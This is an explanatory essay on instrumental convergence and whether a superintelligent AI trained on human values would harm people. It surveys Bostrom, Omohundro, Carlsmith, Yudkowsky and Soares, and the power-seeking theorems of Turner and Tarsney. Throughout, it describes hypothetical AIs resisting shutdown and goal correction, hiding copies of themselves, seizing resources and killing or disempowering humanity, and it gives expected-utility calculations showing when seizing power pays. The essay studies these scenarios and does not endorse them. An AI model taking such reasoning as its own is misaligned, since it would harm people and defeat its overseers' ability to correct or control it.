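# Would a superintelligent AI trained on human values necessarily pursue goals that harm humans?

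## What does the question mean, and what does it take for granted?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and strategy. Nobody has built one yet. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about twenty years over how one would treat people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the pessimistic case in the form that later writers still quote. He argued that a superintelligence could be dangerous with almost any goal, including one that has nothing to do with humans. Since then, companies have built AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing and from human judgements of their answers, which has revived an old objection.

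A believer in the argument might say that whatever aim the machine has, however odd, more energy, material and computers will help it achieve that aim, and being shut down will not. People control those resources and can shut the machine down. On this view, the machine therefore takes the resources and disables the people, who die as field mice die when a farmer ploughs, without the machine having to hate anybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarize the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, on their website If Anyone Builds It: "The issue is not malice, but indifference."

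The reply is that an AI that learned to think from human writing, and to behave from human approval, ought to resemble people, who often pass up gains that would require harming others. A brilliant chemist could poison a rich uncle and get away with it, but hardly any do. The money would help her with nearly everything she wants, but she also cares about her uncle. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives a scholarly version of this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, using himself as the example. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A bolder version, common in popular debate, holds that a mind clever enough to truly understand the pain of others will inevitably care about it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe and reject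 this version in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*.

### Goals, intelligence and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that drivers have many destinations, but nearly all of them stop for fuel. The destination is the final goal and the fuel is the instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

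Thorstad's bank robbery example challenges an inference in Bostrom's formulation of that claim. Bostrom observes that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving any of a wide range of final goals, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad answers that agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the others for one. Bostrom's inference therefore needs an argument that agents will pursue what is useful to them.

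Theorists usually reason about agents with unknown goals by assuming that they maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, called a utility, that reflects how much it wants that outcome. For example, it might give full success 1, modest success 0.6 and failure 0. For each plan, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the plan with the highest total.

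- Cautious plan, with modest success certain: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Bold plan, with a 70% chance of full success: (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.7

The agent takes the bold plan. But suppose that full success would also kill a bystander, and that the agent minds this enough to value the outcome at 0.2 instead of 1. The bold plan is now worth 0.14, so the agent prefers the cautious one. The agent uses the same rule in both cases, and whether its choice is kind or cruel depends on the values it assigns to outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) points out that the rule is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. He also calls the rule a substantive assumption about how agents behave, and he is sceptical of the common argument that every highly optimised agent must end up fitting it.

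This literature uses "intelligence" narrowly. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or goodness. According to his orthogonality thesis, nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The thesis is about which minds could exist, so it allows for a kind superintelligence as well as one that cares only about the digits of pi. Which one a company would actually produce is a separate question.

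A superintelligence also might not have goals at all. Tarsney finds it far from obvious that every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. He expects developers to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out a complex plan by itself can replace human labour, and developers already place language models inside larger systems that make and carry out plans.

Both speeches also assume that the machine would be powerful enough to get its way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, grants this even for an AI somewhat less capable than a superintelligence. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good shot at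 taking over the world if it chose to. He treats whether it would choose to, and under what conditions, as the open question.

### How developers train a language model

The reply depends on how today's systems are made. Most of the leading ones are language models, which contain billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a vast body of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as "blame assignment, repeated" for trillions of tokens. *Pre-training and Fine-tuning*, a course page from Aalto University, lists books, websites and scientific papers as sources of the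 text and puts the scale for large models at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, regardless of the values the text expresses.

A pretrained model continues text. Developers then fine-tune it to answer questions and carry out tasks, a stage many of them call post-training. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel says this stage usually uses demonstrations, preferences or other feedback, and reinforcement learning where a reward is available.

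Demonstrations are examples of the behaviour that developers want, such as a clear answer to a question or a working piece of code, and the model learns to imitate them. For feedback, human raters compare several outputs, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* calls this method by its usual name, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rater can also be an AI. Anthropic has written a long "constitution" that describes the character it wants Claude to have, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude itself ranks possible responses and that these rankings can be used to train later versions.

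Reward for success is a different method, in which developers set the model a task and reward it if it completes the task, as Sara Altman, a data science educator at the software company Posit, describes it. If the task is to write a program, the reward may depend only on whether the program passes its tests, and not on what people think of the model's conduct.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, although more computing power for initial training still helps. This bears on the reply because models learn most from human writing during pretraining. The more of a system's skill comes from reward for results, the less one can infer about its motives from that writing alone.

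### What "trained on human values" can mean

In its weakest sense, "trained on human values" means that the system learned from text that describes those values. Pretraining guarantees that much, and the resulting knowledge can be impressive. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence against the fear that an AI would follow a badly worded instruction to a monstrous conclusion. The evidence has some weight, but it is only a verbal answer to a hypothetical case, and being able to explain what is right does not guarantee doing it.

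People disagree about how much such knowledge affects an AI's motives. In *If AIs are trained on human data ...*, another page of their website, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that such training makes an AI somewhat more likely to care about the things people have words for. They say "this doesn't help much", because caring in the right way is a narrow target. Amodei thinks pretraining gives a model a wide range of humanlike motives or "personas", and that later training selects among them.

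Someone who says an AI was "trained on human values" may mean that developers trained it on human approval. Raters see an answer but not what produced it, so they give it the same rating whether it comes from concern for the user or from a tendency to please raters. The general name for this danger is reward misspecification, in which developers reward a measurable proxy that diverges from what they wanted. Thorstad recounts a small-scale case in which researchers rewarded a simple agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

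In the strongest sense of "trained on human values", the system actually has those values, so it treats a person's suffering as a reason against an act whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic explicitly aims for this. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company hopes for values that are "genuinely held", because it thinks values imposed from outside are likely to be brittle. It also concedes that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise", and it describes Claude as an entity that emerged primarily from human experience but is not human. Bostrom recognized as early as 2012 that an AI might inherit human motives, but he had in mind a digital copy of a particular human brain, which might keep the original's motives if the copying did not corrupt them. A language model learns from what people have written, and it is harder to establish whether motives carry over that way.

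The answer to the title question depends heavily on which of these senses is meant. If the system has the values of a decent person, harming people for gain is nearly ruled out by definition, and the remaining questions are whether those values are good enough and whether they would last. If it has only read about decency, we can't conclude that it would or wouldn't harm people. If it has learned to win approval, we may expect good conduct in situations like those the raters judged, but any further conclusion needs an argument. The chemist in the reply already cares about her uncle. Saying that an AI cares in the same way because it has read about care, or because raters liked its answers, assumes the point at issue. The opposite speech also assumes a disputed point when it starts with a machine whose aim is arbitrary, because the objector denies that training on human material would produce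 such an aim.

The question also assumes that human values are benign, but an AI could be dangerous because it took its values from people. Humans have conquered and enslaved one another, and much of that history is written down. Amodei worries that an AI could carry human moral ideas to an extreme and decide that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals. He also points out that the training text includes many stories in which AIs rebel.

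### How strong a claim, and about what harm

"Necessarily" makes this a stronger claim than saying that harm is likely or possible. If harm is necessary, no superintelligence trained on human values could be harmless, so a single coherent counterexample refutes the claim. If harm is likely by default, most such systems would do harm unless their developers took some special measure that worked. One exception proves little against that claim, and the relevant evidence is how training usually turns out. If harm is merely possible, some realistic course of events leads to it. That claim is the easiest to defend, and it may be enough to justify a great deal of caution if the loss would be irreversible.

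"Harm" also needs a definition. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and an AI has power over humans when they can no longer prevent those outcomes. An agent can seek power modestly, or seek it and fail. Thorstad notes that he hopes to be paid every month, that far fewer people would rob a bank, and that very few want permanent control over humanity. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human control over the future. It could come with extinction, or leave people alive and even comfortable but with no say in anything important.

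Careful writers distinguish an AI's pursuit of power from the harm that might follow, though not everyone who writes on the subject does so consistently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, starts with the premise that some misaligned systems, meaning those with goals that their developers did not intend and people would not want, will seek power over humans. Separate premises state that this will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Tarsney describes several ways in which successful power-seeking might end in catastrophe. The loss of human control might itself be the catastrophe. The AI might also use its power to achieve a final goal that is fatal to humans, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the best means to power might include killing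 or enslaving people so that they could not threaten the AI later.

The pessimists usually defend "likely by default" rather than "necessarily", and the harm they have in mind is extinction or something close to it. In 2012 Bostrom granted that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but added that one with a trivial goal was probably technically easier to build. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* quotes his later view that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Despite the certainty of their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a smarter-than-human AI that cares deeply about humans is not impossible, and that a race to build superintelligences that do not care makes a dire outcome likely.

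Only the sceptics who make the popular empathy argument claim necessity, holding that a clever enough mind must be kind. Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but accepts it as a real risk with a measurable probability. Thorstad concludes that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which leaves open whether they would. Tarsney is somewhere between the camps. He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it is not yet clear how hard it will be to train out bad tendencies. The premises as he reconstructs them support the fairly modest conclusion that nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a very capable agent, that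 it will not seek power.

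## How does the argument get from useful subgoals to human extinction?

The idea that very different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented it at a conference in 2008. Omohundro (2008) chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. Nobody programs the robot to protect itself, but it can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Omohundro explains on his website, Self-Aware Systems, that if someone keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop them permanently. The robot could also play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to break into other machines. In the transcript of his presentation, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

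Omohundro reached this conclusion by thinking about self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient will do better at its task from then on, so a capable system has a reason to rewrite itself. While doing so, it will look for flaws in its own decisions. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off. According to a theorem from economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro expects an AI that can edit itself to remove every such flaw it has the resources to remove. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent with slightly inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anybody clever enough to exploit it.

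Bostrom's 2012 version of the argument assumes less. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid getting into trouble, and nobody would call that a drive. Similarly, a superintelligence would seek power because it had worked out that power would help it achieve its goals, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to work this out. Omohundro's original claim also left room for a designer to prevent these drives, since he defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

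In their 2025 book and on its companion website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the reasoning to a new superintelligence on present-day Earth. They imagine that it has anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, rather than one simple aim such as playing chess, and that happy, free humans are not the best way to satisfy any of them.

### Why the same goals serve so many purposes

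Bostrom lists five convergent goals: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He attaches conditions to each.

Survival helps because most goals take time. An agent that wants something to happen next year can usually make it more likely by surviving until then, even if it places no value on its own existence. Software can also survive through copies, so a program with a thousand of them loses little when someone deletes one. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that an AI would have reason to scatter its copies widely. It would still usually want to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies'.

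An agent also has a reason to keep its goals. If someone alters the chess robot so that it plays checkers too, it will play less chess, which is a loss by its present standards. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is more basic than survival. He allows that an agent might still adopt a new goal of honouring its commitments so that others will make deals with it, or change its goals because it already wants to become compassionate. People sometimes change their goals deliberately too, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it. But the usual tendency to preserve goals is a worry for human safety, because a developer who discovers a mistake in an AI's goals will want to correct it, and the AI will have a reason to prevent the correction.

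Better thinking improves nearly every kind of decision, but it takes time and equipment. Bostrom's example of an animal that gives up some of its capacity to think is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, report a sharper objection from the legal scholar Peter Salib. An AI that cannot control the goals of its improved successor may see self-improvement as a threat, much as human developers might. Bostrom expects the reason for self-improvement to be strongest for an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence and so shape the whole future.

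Technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. Bostrom qualifies this point too, because a technology's usefulness depends on whose goals are being considered. The handloom weavers who fought mechanical looms may have had good reasons, even though the looms made cloth more efficiently. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would probably want space travel and very precise manufacturing, because both would serve an extremely wide range of goals.

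The chess robot could also use resources, such as money for books and tutors, and almost any project uses energy and matter. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an example from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but rewarded neither team for handling objects. The hiders still learned to wall themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to lock the ramp away first, although they had no use for it. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple, that it isn't clear how much planning these AIs did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage such behaviour.

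An AI with a modest goal may still have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to count them again and again. Each count adds less certainty than the one before, but if counting doesn't interfere with its other goals, the AI never has a reason to stop. Bostrom adds that an agent may gain too little from expanding to justify it if its technology requires many resources or its competitors are as strong as it is.

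Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would have preferences about how it carries out its plans. All else equal, it would rather act quickly than slowly, since a plan that takes a century leaves more time for something to go wrong. It would also rather not leave important decisions to others, and it would prefer to have no superintelligent rivals, because they would want a share of the universe. A coalition of AIs would still prefer to have no new rivals, since its members would not want to divide resources further.

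### Three ways in which people might die

None of these goals includes killing anybody, so the argument needs several more steps to get from an AI that seeks power to human extinction. Bales and colleagues ask how the AI would get power, why that would be catastrophic, and why people would deploy such a system at all. A superintelligence might gain power through persuasion, new weapons or the stock market. Less intelligent AIs might gain it through their numbers, because software is easy to copy, or people might hand it over voluntarily, as armies might by letting AI control their drones. Competition could push companies to deploy systems too early, and an AI might appear safe until after deployment.

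People might then die because they are in the AI's way. In an example from Scientific American, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even kill anyone who might interfere. People could also build a competing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an urgent problem for the AI, since it doesn't control when that happens and may have to act before it is ready.

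Useful subgoals lead to extinction only if the AI is strong enough to defeat organised human resistance while people remain enough of a nuisance to be worth removing. Even then, the AI might not need to kill people to stop them from interfering. It could destroy their weapons and chip factories and leave them their farms. Extinction requires the further assumptions that survivors might one day recover, that the AI wants to be almost certain its position is secure, and that it cares so little about people that a small gain in security outweighs every human life.

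The AI might instead want the resources that people live on or are made of. Farmland could hold solar panels, rivers could cool computers, and human bodies contain usable matter. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats but "certainly constitute physical resources". This motive doesn't depend on people being dangerous, so it would persist after the AI had won. But the AI would need technology that can turn ordinary matter into something it values, and goals that more matter would continue to advance. It would also have to prefer taking inhabited land to leaving it alone and using the rest of the solar system. That depends on how much it would lose by sparing people and whether it cares enough to accept that loss.

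People might also die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine factories that copy themselves across the floors of shallow seas, powered by geothermal heat or by fusion fuel from the water. Enough of this industry could make the planet too hot for people. Whether indifference kills depends on the size of the activity and on whether it destroys conditions that bystanders need. Humans have wiped out rainforest species by clearing land, but plankton survive even though humans are equally indifferent to most of them. This path to extinction assumes that people can no longer stop the AI's industry and that the AI gives their deaths almost no weight. The deaths would not be accidental in the usual sense, because a superintelligence would foresee them.

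In all these cases the AI must be able to manage without human workers. If it killed the people who run its power stations before it could replace them, it would lose the electricity it needs to pursue its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagine that it would first hide copies of itself and build its own factories, perhaps by hiring people for small tasks that arouse no suspicion, and attack humanity only later.

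### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's version of the argument makes the intermediate steps explicit. It ends in an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and this could happen without extinction. He claims that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
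2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways after deployment than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and damaging ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of harm between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
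6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their probabilities. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% by May 2022. Someone who gave every premise 80% would arrive at only 26%, so a person can find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion.

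Thorstad points out that instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power is useful for most goals, it is hard to give an AI a useful goal without also giving it a reason to seek power, and an AI whose goals have gone wrong will probably seek it. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between misaligned behaviour and power-seeking with an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten humanity. If the AI also hacks into other computers to serve its favoured town better, or resists the engineers who try to remove it, it has begun to seek power. Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence is that, by default, we should expect a strategically aware AI that plans in pursuit of flawed objectives to seek power in at least some circumstances.

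Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. Training will presumably punish visible attempts to gain power, and it might instil habits of thought that keep the AI from ever considering such plans. But the grid AI would then have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore that fact, which he calls "a delicate dance". Alternatively, its objectives could give a very low score to any plan that involves unauthorised power. He thinks building such a system may be about as hard as giving an AI good objectives in the first place.

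### When seizing more resources pays

An AI that wants more power still has to consider its chances of getting it. Suppose that an AI cares about a single goal and will achieve it with probability 0.6 using the resources it has. If it succeeds in seizing more, the probability rises to 0.9. The attempt fails with probability *p*, in which case people shut the AI down and it does not achieve its goal. An AI that makes the attempt therefore achieves its goal with probability 0.9(1 − *p*), which is greater than 0.6 whenever *p* is below one third.

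| Chance that the attempt fails | Chance of achieving the goal by seizing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | Keep to present resources (0.6) |
| 1/3 | 0.6 | Equal |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | Seize |
| 0.01 | 0.891 | Seize |
| 0 | 0.9 | Seize |

As *p* falls towards zero, the advantage of seizing rises towards 0.3. The same AI, with the same goal, might therefore cooperate when its chance of failure is one in two and turn on people when that chance is one in ten. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that calculates the digits of pi. It works peacefully with people while this yields the most digits, but its behaviour takes a "sinister turn" once it expects to calculate more by destroying them. So a weak system's good conduct is poor evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power.

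The same calculation gives less cause for worry about AIs that might fail to overpower humanity. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AIs that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity would be less likely to succeed and would have less reason to try. On his account, an AI's choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. If trade with people raised the AI's prospects from 0.6 to 0.8, seizing would be worthwhile only when *p* was below one ninth.

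Cooperation can shrink the range of odds at which seizing resources is worthwhile, but some range remains as long as extra resources help at all. The AI with 32 paperclips might already be 99.9% sure of success and gain only another 0.05 of a percentage point from taking over the world's computers. Attempting the takeover would still be worthwhile if its chance of failure were below about one in 2,000. Only an agent far stronger than its opponents could expect odds like that, which is why the argument is usually about superintelligence.

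The calculation includes only the AI's goal, not any concern it might have for the people it takes from. It also doesn't specify how much the AI has to take. Stealing one data centre might be enough to raise its chances of success from 0.6 to 0.9, which would be a serious crime but wouldn't cause human extinction.

### How far an AI would go

Thorstad calls the two parts of Bostrom's inference Goal Realization (things like power would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things). An argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe needs a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (agents would be likely to pursue those things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity).

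The examples of chess robots and paperclips support Goal Realization well. Money is little use to an agent whose goal is to do nothing, but the claim is only about a wide range of goals, not all of them. Goal Pursuit is also plausible in a modest form, for agents that plan ahead and see an opportunity that conflicts with nothing else they value. People save money and look after their health for this sort of reason. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from either claim. It also requires that the AI wants resources without limit, is very likely to win a conflict with people, and cares little or nothing about what they lose. It follows easily once these assumptions are granted, so the dispute is about whether developers would build such an AI.

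Defenders of the argument often get from useful subgoals to extinction by arguing that AIs will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the loss. He thinks the known failures are too slight to make this likely. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys was placed in surroundings full of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. He predicts that broad training will make such errors rarer in more capable systems. But the green tea AI is harmless only because its other values are sound. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI whose values leave people out altogether, and such an AI could do enormous damage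 without overvaluing any one thing.

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* raises a similar objection to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who cite instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that people will succeed in aligning very powerful AIs. Svarc says that a father needs some resources to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Nation states seek power and often come into conflict, but they don't inevitably destroy one another. To conclude that AI would destroy humanity, one would have to show that for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best option all things considered, even if it means destroying humanity. Svarc thinks Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not shown this.

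In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the general point. They say that they never offered instrumental convergence as a proof, and that it only has to lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points. But they think the comparison with states is too comforting. States restrain one another partly because each can seriously damage the others, whereas humanity may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. In the example above, deterrence keeps *p* high. Without it, an AI that already wants what people have is less restrained, but an AI that doesn't want those things still has no motive to take them.

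Cappelen and colleagues also point out that they are considering thousands of years, and that even states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe in that time. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 63% over a thousand years. But the risk from AI could be concentrated in the first decades and fall sharply if people found a reliable method of alignment.

Cappelen and colleagues' most distinctive suggestion is that AIs may live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly destroy them and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An AI in that position would have much stronger reasons to protect itself. They therefore divide the risk into three parts: the probability that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the probability that people treat it very badly, and the probability of catastrophe if both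 are true. With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 3%, which is the size of effect they say they need. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It also depends on people treating AIs badly, whereas Omohundro's chess robot was supposed to be dangerous however well anyone treated it.

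## Do the mathematical results show that most goals lead to seeking power?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, and a sceptic can reply that they chose ones that fit their conclusion. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove results about all goals at once. Their proofs build on a simple counting argument.

Suppose an agent has two options. The first leads to a single outcome, such as shutdown. The second lets the agent pick one of *n* other outcomes later. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we treat every ranking of the *n* + 1 outcomes as equally likely. Each outcome then has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being the agent's favourite. The agent takes the first option only if that outcome is its favourite, so it takes the second with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 2/3 when the second option offers two outcomes and 9/10 when it offers nine.

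This agent takes the second option because that option probably includes its favourite outcome. It doesn't value power or fear shutdown. The calculation doesn't determine whether the *n* outcomes are good or bad for people.

### Why shutdown loses for most reward functions

The best-known proof, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021), extends this counting to agents that act over many steps. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and one two steps later for 81%. A policy is a rule for what to do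 in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest discounted total.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the amount that an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it, and they rescale the total so that it doesn't grow without limit as the discount rate approaches 1:

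power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount rate, *R*(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the best total the agent can collect starting from *s*.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. If it can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), the same as the probability in the small case. The two match because the chance that a random number between 0 and 1 falls below a given value in that range equals that value.

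These values depend on how one draws the rewards. Turner and colleagues use symmetry to get a more general result. Suppose the rewards are 3 for shutdown, 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the garden, so shutdown is best. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three states, and only two of them give shutdown the 3. In the other four, an agent that cares about the long run does better by staying on. The same is true for any three different numbers.

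The general proof assumes that everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart after going right, and that going right offers something extra. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives a different reward function that makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so those that favour left can never be a majority. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most rearrangements of whatever reward function one starts with.

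If an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the situation it ends up in matters. Shutdown is one such situation, and an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. In the game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can die by going left or reach thousands of other long-run situations by going elsewhere. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions make it better not to go left, even though few of those functions resemble the game's own score. The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stand on one particular spot for ever, though it may pause there. The robot can't leave shutdown, so it must avoid shutdown completely if it is to end up anywhere else.

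Even optimal agents don't always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one path has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet the agent takes the more powerful path only a third of the time. That path keeps three final outcomes open, but a shorter route also reaches two of them, so the agent takes the longer path only when the third outcome has the highest reward.

Turner and colleagues warn that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, because real agents see only part of their surroundings and rarely learn optimal policies. Later work has relaxed the requirement that policies be optimal. Turner devoted a chapter of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to learned policies. According to a summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers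 that can be redirected from one goal to another. Their result still describes a tendency across many goals, so it doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

### What counts as more power

Turner assumes that agents add up rewards over time, but an agent might value the future differently. Tarsney's model drops this assumption. His agent works through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent can rank those outcomes in any order. Any plan produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

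Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, under three conditions. The draw must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of any outcomes doesn't change the probabilities. It must be regular, meaning it doesn't rule out any region of possible utilities. And it must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, since such an agent has no goals. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose a more powerful position as a less powerful one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

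In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another because it offers every lottery that the other offers, and some more. An agent can't do worse with the larger set, because it can ignore the additions. Some utility function ranks at least one of the additions above everything in the smaller set, and small changes to that function don't reverse the ranking. The regularity condition gives that function and those close to it a positive total probability. So a random agent sometimes prefers the larger set and never prefers the smaller one, which makes it more likely to choose the larger. For instance, if one door leads only to tea and the other to a choice of tea or coffee, half of all random agents want coffee and take the second door. The other half want tea, which both doors offer, so they toss a coin. In total, 75% take the second door.

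Certainty requires a stronger relation, which Tarsney calls interiority. The larger set of lotteries must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the weaker position, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. In the stronger position, it can give any one of them 60% and the other two 20% each. Whatever the agent would do in the weaker position, it can do slightly better in the stronger one by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes therefore chooses the stronger position. It would also accept a small enough risk of a bad result for a chance to get there.

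Tarsney also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. He does this by relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues swap rewards.

| How the first position's lotteries compare with the second's | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| They include all of the second's, and more | It is more likely to choose the first |
| They extend beyond the second's in every direction | It chooses the first with probability 1 |
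| They include a relabelled copy of the second's, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the first |
| They extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | It is more likely to choose the first |

Survival roughly fits the first row, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually produce much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority are very demanding conditions, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

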